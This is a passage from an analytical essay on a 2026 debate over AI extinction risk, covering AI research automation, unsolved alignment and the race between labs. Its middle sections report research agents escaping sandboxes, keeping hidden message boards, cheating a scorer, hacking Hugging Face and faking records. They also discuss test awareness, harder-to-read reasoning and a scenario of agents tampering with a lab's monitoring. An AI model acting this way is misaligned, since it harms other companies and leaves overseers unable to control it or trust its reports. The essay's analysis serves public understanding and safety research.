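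As recently as February, a simple model by Kwa that METR lists among its *Notes* had put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032. Such forecasts can shift by several years in nine months, and may later shift back.

The new forecasts don't independently confirm the evidence from Anthropic either, because the AI Futures Project based them mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up one lab's research. If METR's figure turned out to be 1.3 rather than 2, the forecasts would lose much of their support. Davidson accepts the figure but says he is less bullish than the AI Futures Project seems to be. Still, the people who had expected a slow year were mostly wrong. Mowshowitz notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15–30% in 2026.

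### Lossy self-improvement

Nathan Lambert accepts that AI speeds up AI research, but he calls his view "lossy self-improvement" because he thinks much of the gain is lost when AI is used to improve AI. Labs still need people to build models and decide which projects get resources. He also describes AI as "jagged", meaning that it is superhuman at mathematics and software engineering but very limited in intuition, creativity and other kinds of reasoning. He expects AI research agents to find more areas where AI can be superhuman, but not to fix the basic limitations of today's language models. He describes self-improvement as a way to use computing power on developing a model instead of on the training run itself, and thinks the return will be far lower than lab insiders believe.

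Lambert wrote this two days after the thread, before any of the autumn's measurements, which fit his view surprisingly well. If Cotra is right, Anthropic needed about ten times the labour to get twice the progress, a very lossy conversion. But a lossy loop can still accelerate. In the model above, doubling capability increased research effort by only half, and progress still sped up because the growing difficulty of finding ideas didn't offset the gain. Lambert would need to show that the losses grow with each round, and so far METR has found no sign of that at Anthropic.

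His point about jaggedness is stronger. Most of the evidence for a speed-up comes from tasks with clear answers, which are also the easiest to train for. If the remaining work in AI research is mostly judging what to try, AI could get much better at everything researchers can score while people still do the slowest step. TasteVal suggests this step is shrinking, but TASTE suggests it hasn't disappeared.

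Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan make a related argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, but they don't assume it ends in superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also argue that how soon AI affects the world will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on AI's capabilities.

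Hospitals and courts will probably change slowly, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology. That is weaker evidence that AI self-improvement will be slow, because a frontier lab can start using its own new model on the day it finishes training, without needing a customer, a regulator or a sceptical profession to agree.

Cal Newport makes a more technical objection in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026). He describes an AI agent as an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step, blindly carries it out and records the result. He doesn't believe such agents can become superintelligent on their own, because he thinks language models are more uneven in ability and more limited than AI companies' press releases suggest.

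Newport's description is accurate, but it doesn't show how much such programs can do. A program this simple is only as capable as the model it uses, and the same description would fit the roughly 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem for OpenAI. His case therefore depends on the claim that language models will stay limited, which is the point in dispute.

### "Hack anything"

AI has clearly become much better at hacking, as the Hugging Face attack showed. In June, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence on Claude Mythos Preview and found that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws, though it was unclear how much better it was at finding them. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography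 that protects the internet.

The word "anything" still goes too far. The two companies said the weaknesses did not affect the newer American encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers, and the Financial Times reported that they did not break RSA-2048, widely used in online finance. Intelligence doesn't help an attacker guess a random key. At a billion billion guesses per second, trying every 128-bit key would take about ten trillion years, so an AI would have to find a flaw in the mathematics, steal the key or trick somebody into handing it over. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair flaws first. Newport adds that, unlike ordinary coding agents, the agents behind the summer's attacks had hacking tools, few safety checks and days to run without supervision.

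Coxon was writing about AI systems that don't exist yet, so the limits of today's AI don't refute him. His claim would have been easier to defend if he had written that AI will soon be able to break into most computer systems that people use. That would be enough for his argument, because an AI trying to get money or computing power would need only some weak targets.

### "Overnight"

In mathematics, "overnight" is only a slight exaggeration. OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The community behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, certified it the next day. This second proof makes it much harder to call the Navier–Stokes result an isolated success, as one still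 could when Coxon wrote the thread.

"Any field" is an overstatement. A computer can check whether a mathematical proof is right, and mathematicians don't have to grow cells, build equipment or wait for patients to recover. An AI might design a promising cancer drug in an afternoon, but finding out whether it helps people live five years longer takes about five years. Better simulations could shorten some of that work, but doctors would still want to see results in patients. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's argument is strongest here, because a discovery doesn't transform medicine until hospitals use it.

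AI research is somewhere between mathematics and medicine, but closer to mathematics. Its experiments run on chips the lab already controls, many finish within days, and a falling loss is easy to measure. Coxon's argument depends on AI speeding up AI research, and it would be only slightly weaker if medicine took decades to catch up.

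## Whether anyone could control such systems

Even if AI surpasses people at nearly everything, Coxon's warning still depends on people being unable to control it. He never argued that they would be unable to. He only asked lab researchers whether they wanted to start a superintelligent training run "without a rigorous understanding of its mind". Senior people at both of his former employers agree that alignment is unsolved, so this part of his case is strong. There is much less evidence that losing control would lead to everyone dying.

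### Why alignment is unsolved

When ordinary software misbehaves, programmers can look for the faulty line, but a language model has no such line to find. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, calls AI "grown more than designed". An algorithm repeats a simple adjustment an enormous number of times. Researchers can explain small mechanisms inside the result but not its overall behaviour, much like neuroscientists studying a brain. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that Marks told readers researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior".

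Pachocki describes two main methods. In one, a second AI usually scores the model's actions against written principles, and training rewards the actions that comply. This works well on average but can fail in situations that training didn't cover. The other method steers the model towards the decent behaviour it picked up from human writing. Later training on very hard tasks can undo this, because the model may learn to adapt its well-meaning reasoning to whatever achieves the goal.

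He says the fundamental challenge is generalisation, meaning whether values taught in training carry over to new situations. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) uses the term "dangerous inputs" for situations in which an AI could go rogue and succeed. Developers can't safely test a model in those situations, so they have to test it where failure does little harm and hope its good behaviour carries over. A shopkeeper has the same problem when leaving a new cashier alone with £5 million after watching them handle a £50 till for a month.

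Testing also misses rare failures. If a model passes 10,000 randomly chosen tests, testers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than 3 times in 10,000, because (1 − 0.0003)^10,000 ≈ 0.05. A model that does a million tasks a day could still fail up to 300 times a day. This estimate holds only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

Test awareness undermines that assumption. Coxon told Axios that models "will think about the fact that they're being tested". Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars similarly recognised emissions tests and cut pollution until they were over, so regulators' measurements were accurate but nearly useless. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a model could learn something similar without anyone intending it if training rewards it for doing well whenever somebody is checking.

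Developers' best defence has been to read the model's reasoning. Many models write out a chain of thought in words before they answer. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish its content, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But Pachocki reports that the company can rely on the chain of thought less and less, because newer models mix their reasoning with messages that OpenAI has to supervise, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing anything down. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), published in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, raised the same concern about OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra.

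People might also be unable to judge a superintelligence's work. A beginner at chess can't tell a grandmaster's sacrifice from a blunder until the game is nearly over. A computer can check a mathematical proof that no human could follow, but no comparable check exists for a plan to protect a power grid or for the design of the next AI. If judges reward a model for work that looks good to them, it learns to produce work that looks good, whether or not it is. Labs can use other AI models as judges, but then someone has to know that those models are trustworthy.

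### What "no plan" means

Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. The Next Web wrote that the company is not on a path to finding a plan, which is a stronger claim, because Hubinger's wording allows that it might be on track.

Hubinger's admission covers only superintelligence, which nobody has built. He didn't say the problem was impossible, and Anthropic has methods for aligning its present models and a large team working on better methods. He also spoke only about Anthropic, but two days before the thread, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.

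In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), first written for colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but said he was very worried about future ones. He said he would probably choose the values Claude 3 Opus would hold after ideal reflection over those a typical human would. A month earlier, he had been an internal reviewer of Bowman, Wagner and colleagues' *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned actions by the company's deployed models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe.

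Both documents came before the break-ins of summer 2026, but SecureWorld's *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Exposes a Real AI Containment Gap* (2026) notes that Hubinger still called the risk from current models low after the break-ins. The article also reports that Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that studies frontier labs' safety practices, found that few of the top labs had published a plan for shutting down a model that resists human control. A company could write such a plan without first solving alignment.

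### The case that the methods are improving

Pachocki says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic argue that more powerful models mostly follow users' intentions better, though the consequences can be worse when they don't.

These are the companies' own judgements, and test awareness makes them hard to check. A model that does better on alignment tests may be better behaved, better at spotting tests, or both, and it is hard to tell which from its scores.

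Optimists think that alignment training already generalizes surprisingly well. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* cites research on models trained to follow a narrow range of instructions, and Claude's sensible answers to strange ethical dilemmas the author posed. *Alignment will happen by default* considers the objection that today's models behave well only because they are too weak to take over, and replies that people can read the models' reasoning, which is mostly honest. This is a good argument about models whose reasoning people can read, but it becomes less convincing as monitoring gets weaker.

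The labs also hope that stronger models will work out how to align even stronger ones. Paul Christiano discussed this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who summarises the interview in Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. Christiano expects better scoring of models' work to help for a while, but he gives each of today's approaches, taken alone, at most a 50% chance of keeping a superintelligence under human control. The hope is therefore that AI will find a solution while it is improving itself.

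Several approaches together could have better odds than any one of them. If three approaches each have a 40% chance of working, and their outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. But if all three depend on people being able to tell good alignment research from bad, they will tend to fail together, and the probability could be close to 40%. Using AI to do the research makes this shared weakness more likely, because people would have to judge work they may not fully understand, done by a system they don't yet know is aligned.

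### The Hugging Face attack

Coxon's main evidence that AI is "not under control" was a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI published its account the following month in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

In May and June, OpenAI was training several research models that it didn't intend to release. It ran their agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers, many of which had no internet access and no way to contact other agents. Some agents got around both restrictions and left notes for each other in an internal software service, using it as a message board. One team at OpenAI saw signs of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the problem in July didn't know about the message board. A security tool also raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*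 (2026).

On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to delete the messages, and restarted its tests. By 8 July the agents had built a new message board.

The models were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it gives to customers' models because it wanted to see what the models being tested could do.

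The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They reasoned that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, so they spent days trying to fool it. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, most often to find out how the scorer worked. But OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents got their answers, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

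The agents used login details they had found online, along with previously unknown software flaws, to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtain some private data. They then turned back to OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI noticed on 19 July, more than a week after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers, and began shutting the tests down.

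Some agents read the message board, reasoned that the hacking was unethical and left without taking part. Another hesitated because it had no permission to harm real infrastructure, then went ahead when a different agent posted "GO". Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, was struck by how readily agents sacrificed their own tasks to help the group. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents faked part of the record of what they were doing. These fakes were mostly obvious trial runs for deceiving the scorer, and Greenblatt writes that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans.

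OpenAI asked the outside investigators, METR and Redwood, to cover only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out. That left out the earlier message boards and most of the attack on OpenAI. The investigators also didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or how far the agents had got into either company's systems.

### A warning shot or a familiar failure

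OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot". Cotra, one of the investigators, writes that compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the attack feels to her "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She doesn't expect a takeover within another six months, but she expects agents to be able by then to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, which she thinks could eventually lead to a takeover.

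Security experts who spoke to Scientific American saw a more familiar security problem. "The current incidents that we've had have generally been security incidents", Artem Dinaburg of the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits told Hall, in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. He accepts that alignment looks much harder than his own work, but says better security may be the more attainable place to start if the immediate danger is agents getting into systems they shouldn't touch.

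OpenAI's findings support him. The company had several warnings and failed to act on them. It had not been running its current monitoring on these tests. That monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though OpenAI had improved it with hindsight. In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. One reader of Cotra's post asked why OpenAI hadn't simply used machines with no connection to anything else.

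In *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, Moody (2026) objects that talk of rogue agents treats software as a person and obscures more important issues. Another of Cotra's readers suggested that the agents may just have been trying very hard to finish a task, using communication and concealment as means to that end. This could well be true, but it isn't very reassuring, because people who fear superintelligence mostly expect it to do harm in pursuit of some goal, and these agents broke into another company for a test score.

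Anthropic changed its mind about the same question. In July it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during three tests that should have had no internet connection, and it mainly blamed its own operations. In September, after finding a fourth case, it gave more weight to the models' biased reasoning and recklessness, Hall reports. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains that OpenAI still treats the problem as mostly mundane.

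The security experts have the better explanation of why nobody stopped the July attack sooner, but it doesn't explain why hundreds of agents attempted it, which is a failure of alignment. Their explanation is also less reassuring about the future, because tighter oversight works well while the overseers can understand what they are watching, and OpenAI already finds its models' reasoning harder to monitor. Nidhi Aggarwal of the security company HackerOne also told Hall that thousands of motivated agents working together will eventually find a way through.

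Still, the attack is weak evidence that people would permanently lose control of AI. The agents weren't trying to stay hidden for long or to gain lasting power, and OpenAI stopped them once it noticed.

### From losing control to extinction

If a lab does build a superintelligence, several more things have to go wrong before everyone dies.

For Coxon's warning to come true, an AI's goals would have to conflict with what people want. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss an "alignment survival story", in which AI becomes extremely powerful but people survive because they have aligned it with human values. Optimists find this likely because today's models already follow instructions and understand ethics fairly well. Cappelen and his colleagues doubt it, partly because they expect AI systems to form goals that conflict with those of humans. Instrumental convergence implies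 that an AI could resist being switched off even if its goals weren't hostile.

The AI would also have to get beyond correction. Its developer knows where its chips are, so people can turn it off, but only if they realise that they need to. Cotra describes how a group of agents could hide inside an AI company, tamper with its monitoring and draw newer models into the group while the company handed more of its work to them. Eventually governments and armies might depend on the same systems, and switching them off would be very disruptive even if someone discovered the problem. Each stage would give people another chance to notice, though, and the July agents were clumsy, getting in each other's way and ignoring requests to pause.

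For a dangerous AI to kill everyone, other AI systems would have to fail to stop it. Pachocki thinks the need for defence against dangerous AI is the strongest argument for quickly training much smarter models. But the defending models would have to be aligned too. If several labs use similar training methods, their models may share the same faults. In July, many agents also readily adopted goals from agents they had no reason to trust.

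Finally, the AI has to kill everyone. This is where I would expect the most resistance from a sceptic, and it deserves some.

Taking control of a government doesn't require killing its citizens, and an AI would at first need people to run power stations and make chips. Killing eight billion people, including those in remote villages and islands, would also be far harder than seizing power.

The usual reply is that an AI could deceive or pay people until robots could replace them. It could then use something like an engineered pathogen, which Pachocki lists among the dangers AI might make possible. It wouldn't need to hate anyone to do this, just as people have driven many species to extinction simply by taking over their land. But people have also made some effort to save species they like, and an AI whose training had only partly worked might care about humans a little. Nothing that happened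 in 2026 shows which outcome is more likely.

### Multiplying the steps

These steps can be grouped into three probabilities:

P(extinction) = P(superintelligence by 2030) × P(loss of control, given superintelligence) × P(extinction, given both).

The table uses invented figures for two people, one worried and one sceptical. The last column shows the sceptic's total if they accepted the worried person's figure for that row alone.

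| Step | Worried | Sceptical | Sceptic's new total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence by 2030 | 50% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Loss of control, given superintelligence | 40% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Extinction, given both | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| **All three multiplied** | **10%** | **0.1%** | |

The totals differ by a factor of 100 (5 × 2 × 10). The biggest disagreement, a factor of 10, is about whether an AI beyond human control would kill everyone, and the smallest, a factor of 2, is about whether people would lose control.

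Real people may disagree on other points. Newport doesn't believe the labs can build superintelligence, so for him the first figure is close to zero. Christiano told Patel that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. The worried person's 50% by 2030 looks fairly modest by comparison.

The 10% isn't quite the probability of Coxon's headline claim, because the calculation sets a deadline only for the arrival of superintelligence. If the AI took several years to gain control or to kill everyone, extinction could come after 2030. The calculation also leaves out other routes to extinction, such as terrorists using a weaker AI to design a biological weapon.

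The Hugging Face attack convinced few sceptics that extinction was likely because it is mainly evidence about control. If the attack led a sceptic to double their estimated probability of losing control from 20% to 40%, their estimate of extinction would rise only from 0.1% to 0.2%. To get near 10%, they would also need reasons to expect superintelligence soon and to think that it would kill everyone. Coxon's thread addresses the timing but doesn't explain why superintelligence would kill everyone.

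## Why companies that fear AI keep building it

Coxon said that many people at OpenAI have not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic have but feel locked in a race. Marks wrote that developers across the industry keep building AI partly for commercial reasons and partly because they believe less responsible rivals would abuse the technology or build it less safely.

### OpenAI and the stakes

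Two days before the thread, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote that racing "at all costs seems absurd once one internalizes the seriousness of the stakes", a remark quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Coxon wrote that many at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized" the stakes, though Pachocki could be an exception.

But on the day of the thread, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training on 28 August a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, Nolan reported. Training began nine days before Pachocki's post, in which he also favoured voluntary slowing and binding rules for all AI companies. OpenAI kept going even though at least one of its most senior people understood the stakes, so Coxon's explanation must be incomplete.

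David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, offered another explanation when he resigned that autumn. He wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI had "thrived by trial and error", finding problems and improving its guardrails in response, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). A company that works this way can take the danger seriously and still think it should reduce it by building the next model and seeing what goes wrong. Robinson objected that this method guarantees periodic failures, which grow as AI becomes more capable. Trial and error suits failures that people can recover from, and they might not recover from a superintelligence beyond human control.

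### Anthropic's case for taking part

Anthropic argues that powerful AI is coming whether or not the company builds it, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave the frontier to others. The constitution it publishes for Claude, which describes how the model should think and behave, calls this strategy a calculated bet.

Amodei gave a fuller defence in October 2026, replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI policy campaigner who had criticised Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply. Amodei calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic can raise the standard for the whole industry by showing that AI can be built responsibly. He says he has learned repeatedly that this works far better when the company doing it is at the frontier.

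If Anthropic stopped, its researchers and customers would mostly go to its competitors, and the next model would probably arrive only a little later. Safety researchers also need to study the strongest models, because weak ones don't show the same faults. Studying a chatbot from 2022, for example, could not have taught anyone how 1,200 agents conspire to cheat on a hacking test. A leading company can also influence laws and its rivals' practices, and rivals are unlikely to copy a lab that has dropped out.

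Amodei also listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost. It supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular. It put strict biological safeguards on its models, delayed the release of Claude Mythos, and refused to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that these were expensive, though he thinks Anthropic had to do several of them for other reasons.

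The argument has changed a little over the years. Amodei once said that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build much bigger models than everyone else, and should do its safety work on models reasonably close to the state of the art. By 2026 the company was saying that "you can't do safety from second place", a remark on Calvin's list that Amodei conceded could have been handled better. A lab can study dangerous behaviour from slightly behind the leader unless it has to be first, and every lab that thinks it has to be first makes the others hurry.

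### The official responses

*‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that neither company immediately answered the Associated Press. Anthropic later gave a fuller response in City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. A spokesperson said the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". It pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities, such as in hacking and biology, and to its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it should slow development or strengthen its safeguards. The spokesperson also said the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable way" for AI companies to pace the release of powerful models.

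The response didn't dispute that AI could kill everyone or that Anthropic was racing. It also mentioned pacing releases, but Coxon's worry starts with training, before any release. A lab could keep a model from the public for a year while using it to build the next one.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have officially replied to the thread. When Robinson resigned, the company said it continues to improve its safety measures.

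### A race partly of their own making

Coxon's first objection to Anthropic's rationale is that fear of rivals makes the race worse. He told Axios that there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China.

A small game shows how this could happen. Suppose two labs score the possible outcomes from 0 to 10. Slowing down together is worth 10 to each lab, racing while the other slows is worth 8, racing each other is worth 4, and slowing down alone is worth 0. If a lab thinks the other will slow down with probability *p*, slowing is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*). Slowing is better only if *p* is above two thirds.

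Two labs that each put *p* at 50% would therefore both race, although both would rather slow down together. Each would then see the other racing and conclude it had been right to worry. If each had put *p* at 80%, both would have slowed down.

Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, calls the industry a "ridiculous prisoner's dilemma" in which each lab's founders were trying to stop another lab from winning. In a true prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, so the labs would break any agreement that nobody enforced. The game above is more hopeful because a lab that fears extinction gains less from winning. Such labs mainly need good evidence that the others are slowing down too.

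*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a 13 September blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, explaining why he keeps working on technology that he expects to replace him. Liu wrote that other companies' models would develop anyway if he slacked off, so he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too". He particularly didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. His reasoning is close to Anthropic's own, except that he sees Anthropic as the irresponsible rival. Liu is only one researcher, and he was mostly worried about inequality and his job rather than extinction, but his post shows that a careful lab's lead doesn't necessarily reassure its competitors.

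Max Tegmark, a physicist who chairs the Future of Life Institute, argues that the companies also helped create the conditions they complain about. According to Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge*, he thinks AI companies stalled regulation for years and might have prevented the race from escalating if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law. This criticism is less fair to Anthropic, which backed SB 53, than to most of its rivals. But Amodei has said in a statement that he supports expanding America's energy supply "in order to win the AI race".

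Some of the fear is surely justified. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that President Trump, asked about AI safety days before the thread, talked instead about beating China. A lab that slowed down alone in September 2026 couldn't have expected the American government to make its competitors do the same. Coxon has a stronger case if he means that the labs underestimate how many people at rival labs would also like to slow down. More than 1,000 lab employees had said in July that they wanted the means to slow down.

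### When joining the race makes it safer

Anthropic could be right that it makes the race safer and still increase the risk overall, if taking part makes a slowdown less likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careful lab stays out and the others race, 15% if it joins them, and 5% if everyone agrees to slow down. Suppose also that the chance of an agreement is 40% if the careful lab stays out, but only 10% if it joins, because a stronger competitor makes everyone else more anxious. Then

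- staying out gives a risk of 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%;
- joining gives a risk of 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 15% = 14%.

The choices are equally dangerous, although the lab makes the race itself a quarter less risky. Small changes to the assumptions about joining break the tie:

| If the careful lab joins | Chance of agreement | Risk in a race | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 10% | 15% | 14% |
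| Joining doesn't affect the chance of agreement | 40% | 15% | 11% |
| Joining makes agreement more likely | 50% | 15% | 10% |
| The lab makes the race much safer | 10% | 10% | 9.5% |
| The lab makes the race only slightly safer | 10% | 18% | 16.7% |
| The lab makes the race no safer | 10% | 20% | 18.5% |

Coxon and Anthropic therefore disagree mostly about how much safer a careful lab makes the race and how its presence affects the chance of a slowdown. They can still agree completely about how dangerous superintelligence is.

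A careful lab makes the race safer by behaving well and getting others to copy it, but it also adds a strong competitor, and neither effect is easy to estimate. Calvin's list included $500 billion in deals for computing power and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei called these ordinary business, which they are for a company at the frontier, but they also push other companies to spend more.

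Staying in the race could make an agreement to slow AI development easier or harder to reach. A leading lab that wants to slow down can propose terms and offer to accept them first, while a lab that has dropped out has no slowdown of its own to offer. Amodei signed the July statement on pacing AI, and his signature would have mattered much less if he ran a small research institute. But an agreement is harder to reach with more strong competitors, and Liu's post suggests that fear of Anthropic is a reason to race.

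In the example, the risk is 5% with an agreement and at least 15% without one. Even a lab that is right to join the race should therefore work hard for an agreement. Raising the probability of an agreement by ten percentage points lowers the total risk by one point if the lab has joined and by one and a half points if it hasn't.

### Whether a company may decide

Coxon also wrote that nobody should launch this gamble "from a private company's Slack". This objection is about consent, so it would hold even if Anthropic had worked out the risks correctly.

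Anthropic might lower everyone's risk by joining the AI race and still have no right to make that choice for eight billion people. Suppose an operation would cut a patient's chance of dying from 20% to 15%. A surgeon who performs it on a conscious patient without asking has wronged them, even if it was the right operation and the patient recovers.

Anthropic's best argument for acting without the public's consent is that it faces an emergency, like a surgeon who can't ask an unconscious patient. Governments in 2026 were doing little to decide the matter, and if Anthropic stopped, the public would still face the risk from other labs without having a choice. But the public, unlike the patient, can answer, and a company that believes it is acting in an emergency should be trying hard to hand the decision over.

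Anthropic has done some of this. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that Amodei had stood out in the industry by calling for mandatory government vetting of the most advanced AI systems before release. That would give the public, through its government, a chance to block a release, though not necessarily the training run. But the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have made it very hard for the executive branch to block an AI company's systems, according to Mowshowitz's account of Calvin's criticism.

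If Congress voted to allow a 14% risk of catastrophe, that wouldn't make the technology safer, and people outside the United States would have had no vote. A government eager to beat China might well tell the labs to go faster. Coxon's two objections could therefore lead to different policies. Handing the decision to an elected government answers the objection about consent, but only slowing down or solving alignment reduces the danger.

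### How sure a lab should be

Coxon's third objection is that an attempt to "speedrun alignment" should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". By this standard, it isn't enough for Anthropic to think joining the race is slightly better than staying out. In the example above, nobody could be extraordinarily confident about either choice, because the totals depend on guesses about what other companies and governments would do.

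Staying out is also risky, so it is fair to ask why only a lab that builds should have to be so sure. If Anthropic stayed out and a careless competitor then caused a catastrophe that Anthropic could have prevented, its caution would have led to deaths. One reason to demand more certainty from a lab that builds is that waiting is easier to reverse. A lab can resume work after a year's pause, but nobody can undo the release of a superintelligence that people can't control. Amodei would presumably reply that a lab that pauses alone falls behind and loses its influence, which may also be hard to reverse.

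This makes Coxon's standard much more convincing for the industry as a whole than for one company. If every leading lab slowed down together, none would lose its place, and the case for rushing would depend on the benefits of getting superintelligence sooner. The labs also hope that AI will align its own successors, and people would need the extra time to check whether that was working before each new generation took over the work.

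### What Coxon saw at Anthropic

Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors. Critics rarely volunteer facts that weaken their case, so the admission is probably sincere. It supports one part of Anthropic's rationale, the claim that it is more careful than others.

Coxon's account is not very strong evidence of what happens inside Anthropic. Shultz (2026), in *The AI Industry and Its Allies Aren't Serious About Slowing Down*, complains that none of Coxon's interviews made clear how much he knew about the company's inner workings. Shultz also notes that Coxon wrongly said nothing ever leaks from Anthropic. As a pretraining researcher, Coxon wouldn't necessarily have heard if the company had shortened a safety test.

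In February 2026, about three months before Coxon joined, Anthropic rewrote its responsible scaling policy and dropped its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance that the risks were under control. The change, which Anthropic announced openly, is the clearest example of the kind of concession that Coxon predicted competition would cause. Amodei defends it as necessary for flexibility. City AM reported a smaller example from the week of Coxon's thread, when the Financial Times found that Britain's AI Security Institute had not received access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

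According to Huamani, Anthropic had said shortly before the thread that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". It is hard to judge from a few months of good behaviour whether it does so, because the pressure to choose speed will be greatest when a rival is about to overtake it.

### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It says that Anthropic is racing to build self-improving AI first, despite having warned that people could lose control of such systems or that a few could use them to gain too much power. It accuses the company of using safety to attract investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for "self-serving regulation", and concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". Constantin's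 *‘Not a safe AI company’* (2026) names the organiser as the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit whose newsletter had covered Coxon's resignation. The centre's own *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says only that it "joined" the coalition, but the contact addresses on the statement's website belong to the centre.

The signatories included:

- the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart, an economist, and Sheldon Glashow, a physicist;
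- Judea Pearl, a winner of the Turing Award in computer science, and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics;
- the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Harvard lawyers Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe;
- Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had attacked in July;
- Tegmark and Nate Soares, who have long warned about superintelligence;
- Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible.

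Coxon's name is not among the roughly 90 displayed on the website, but he spoke the next day at a protest of more than 100 people outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters.

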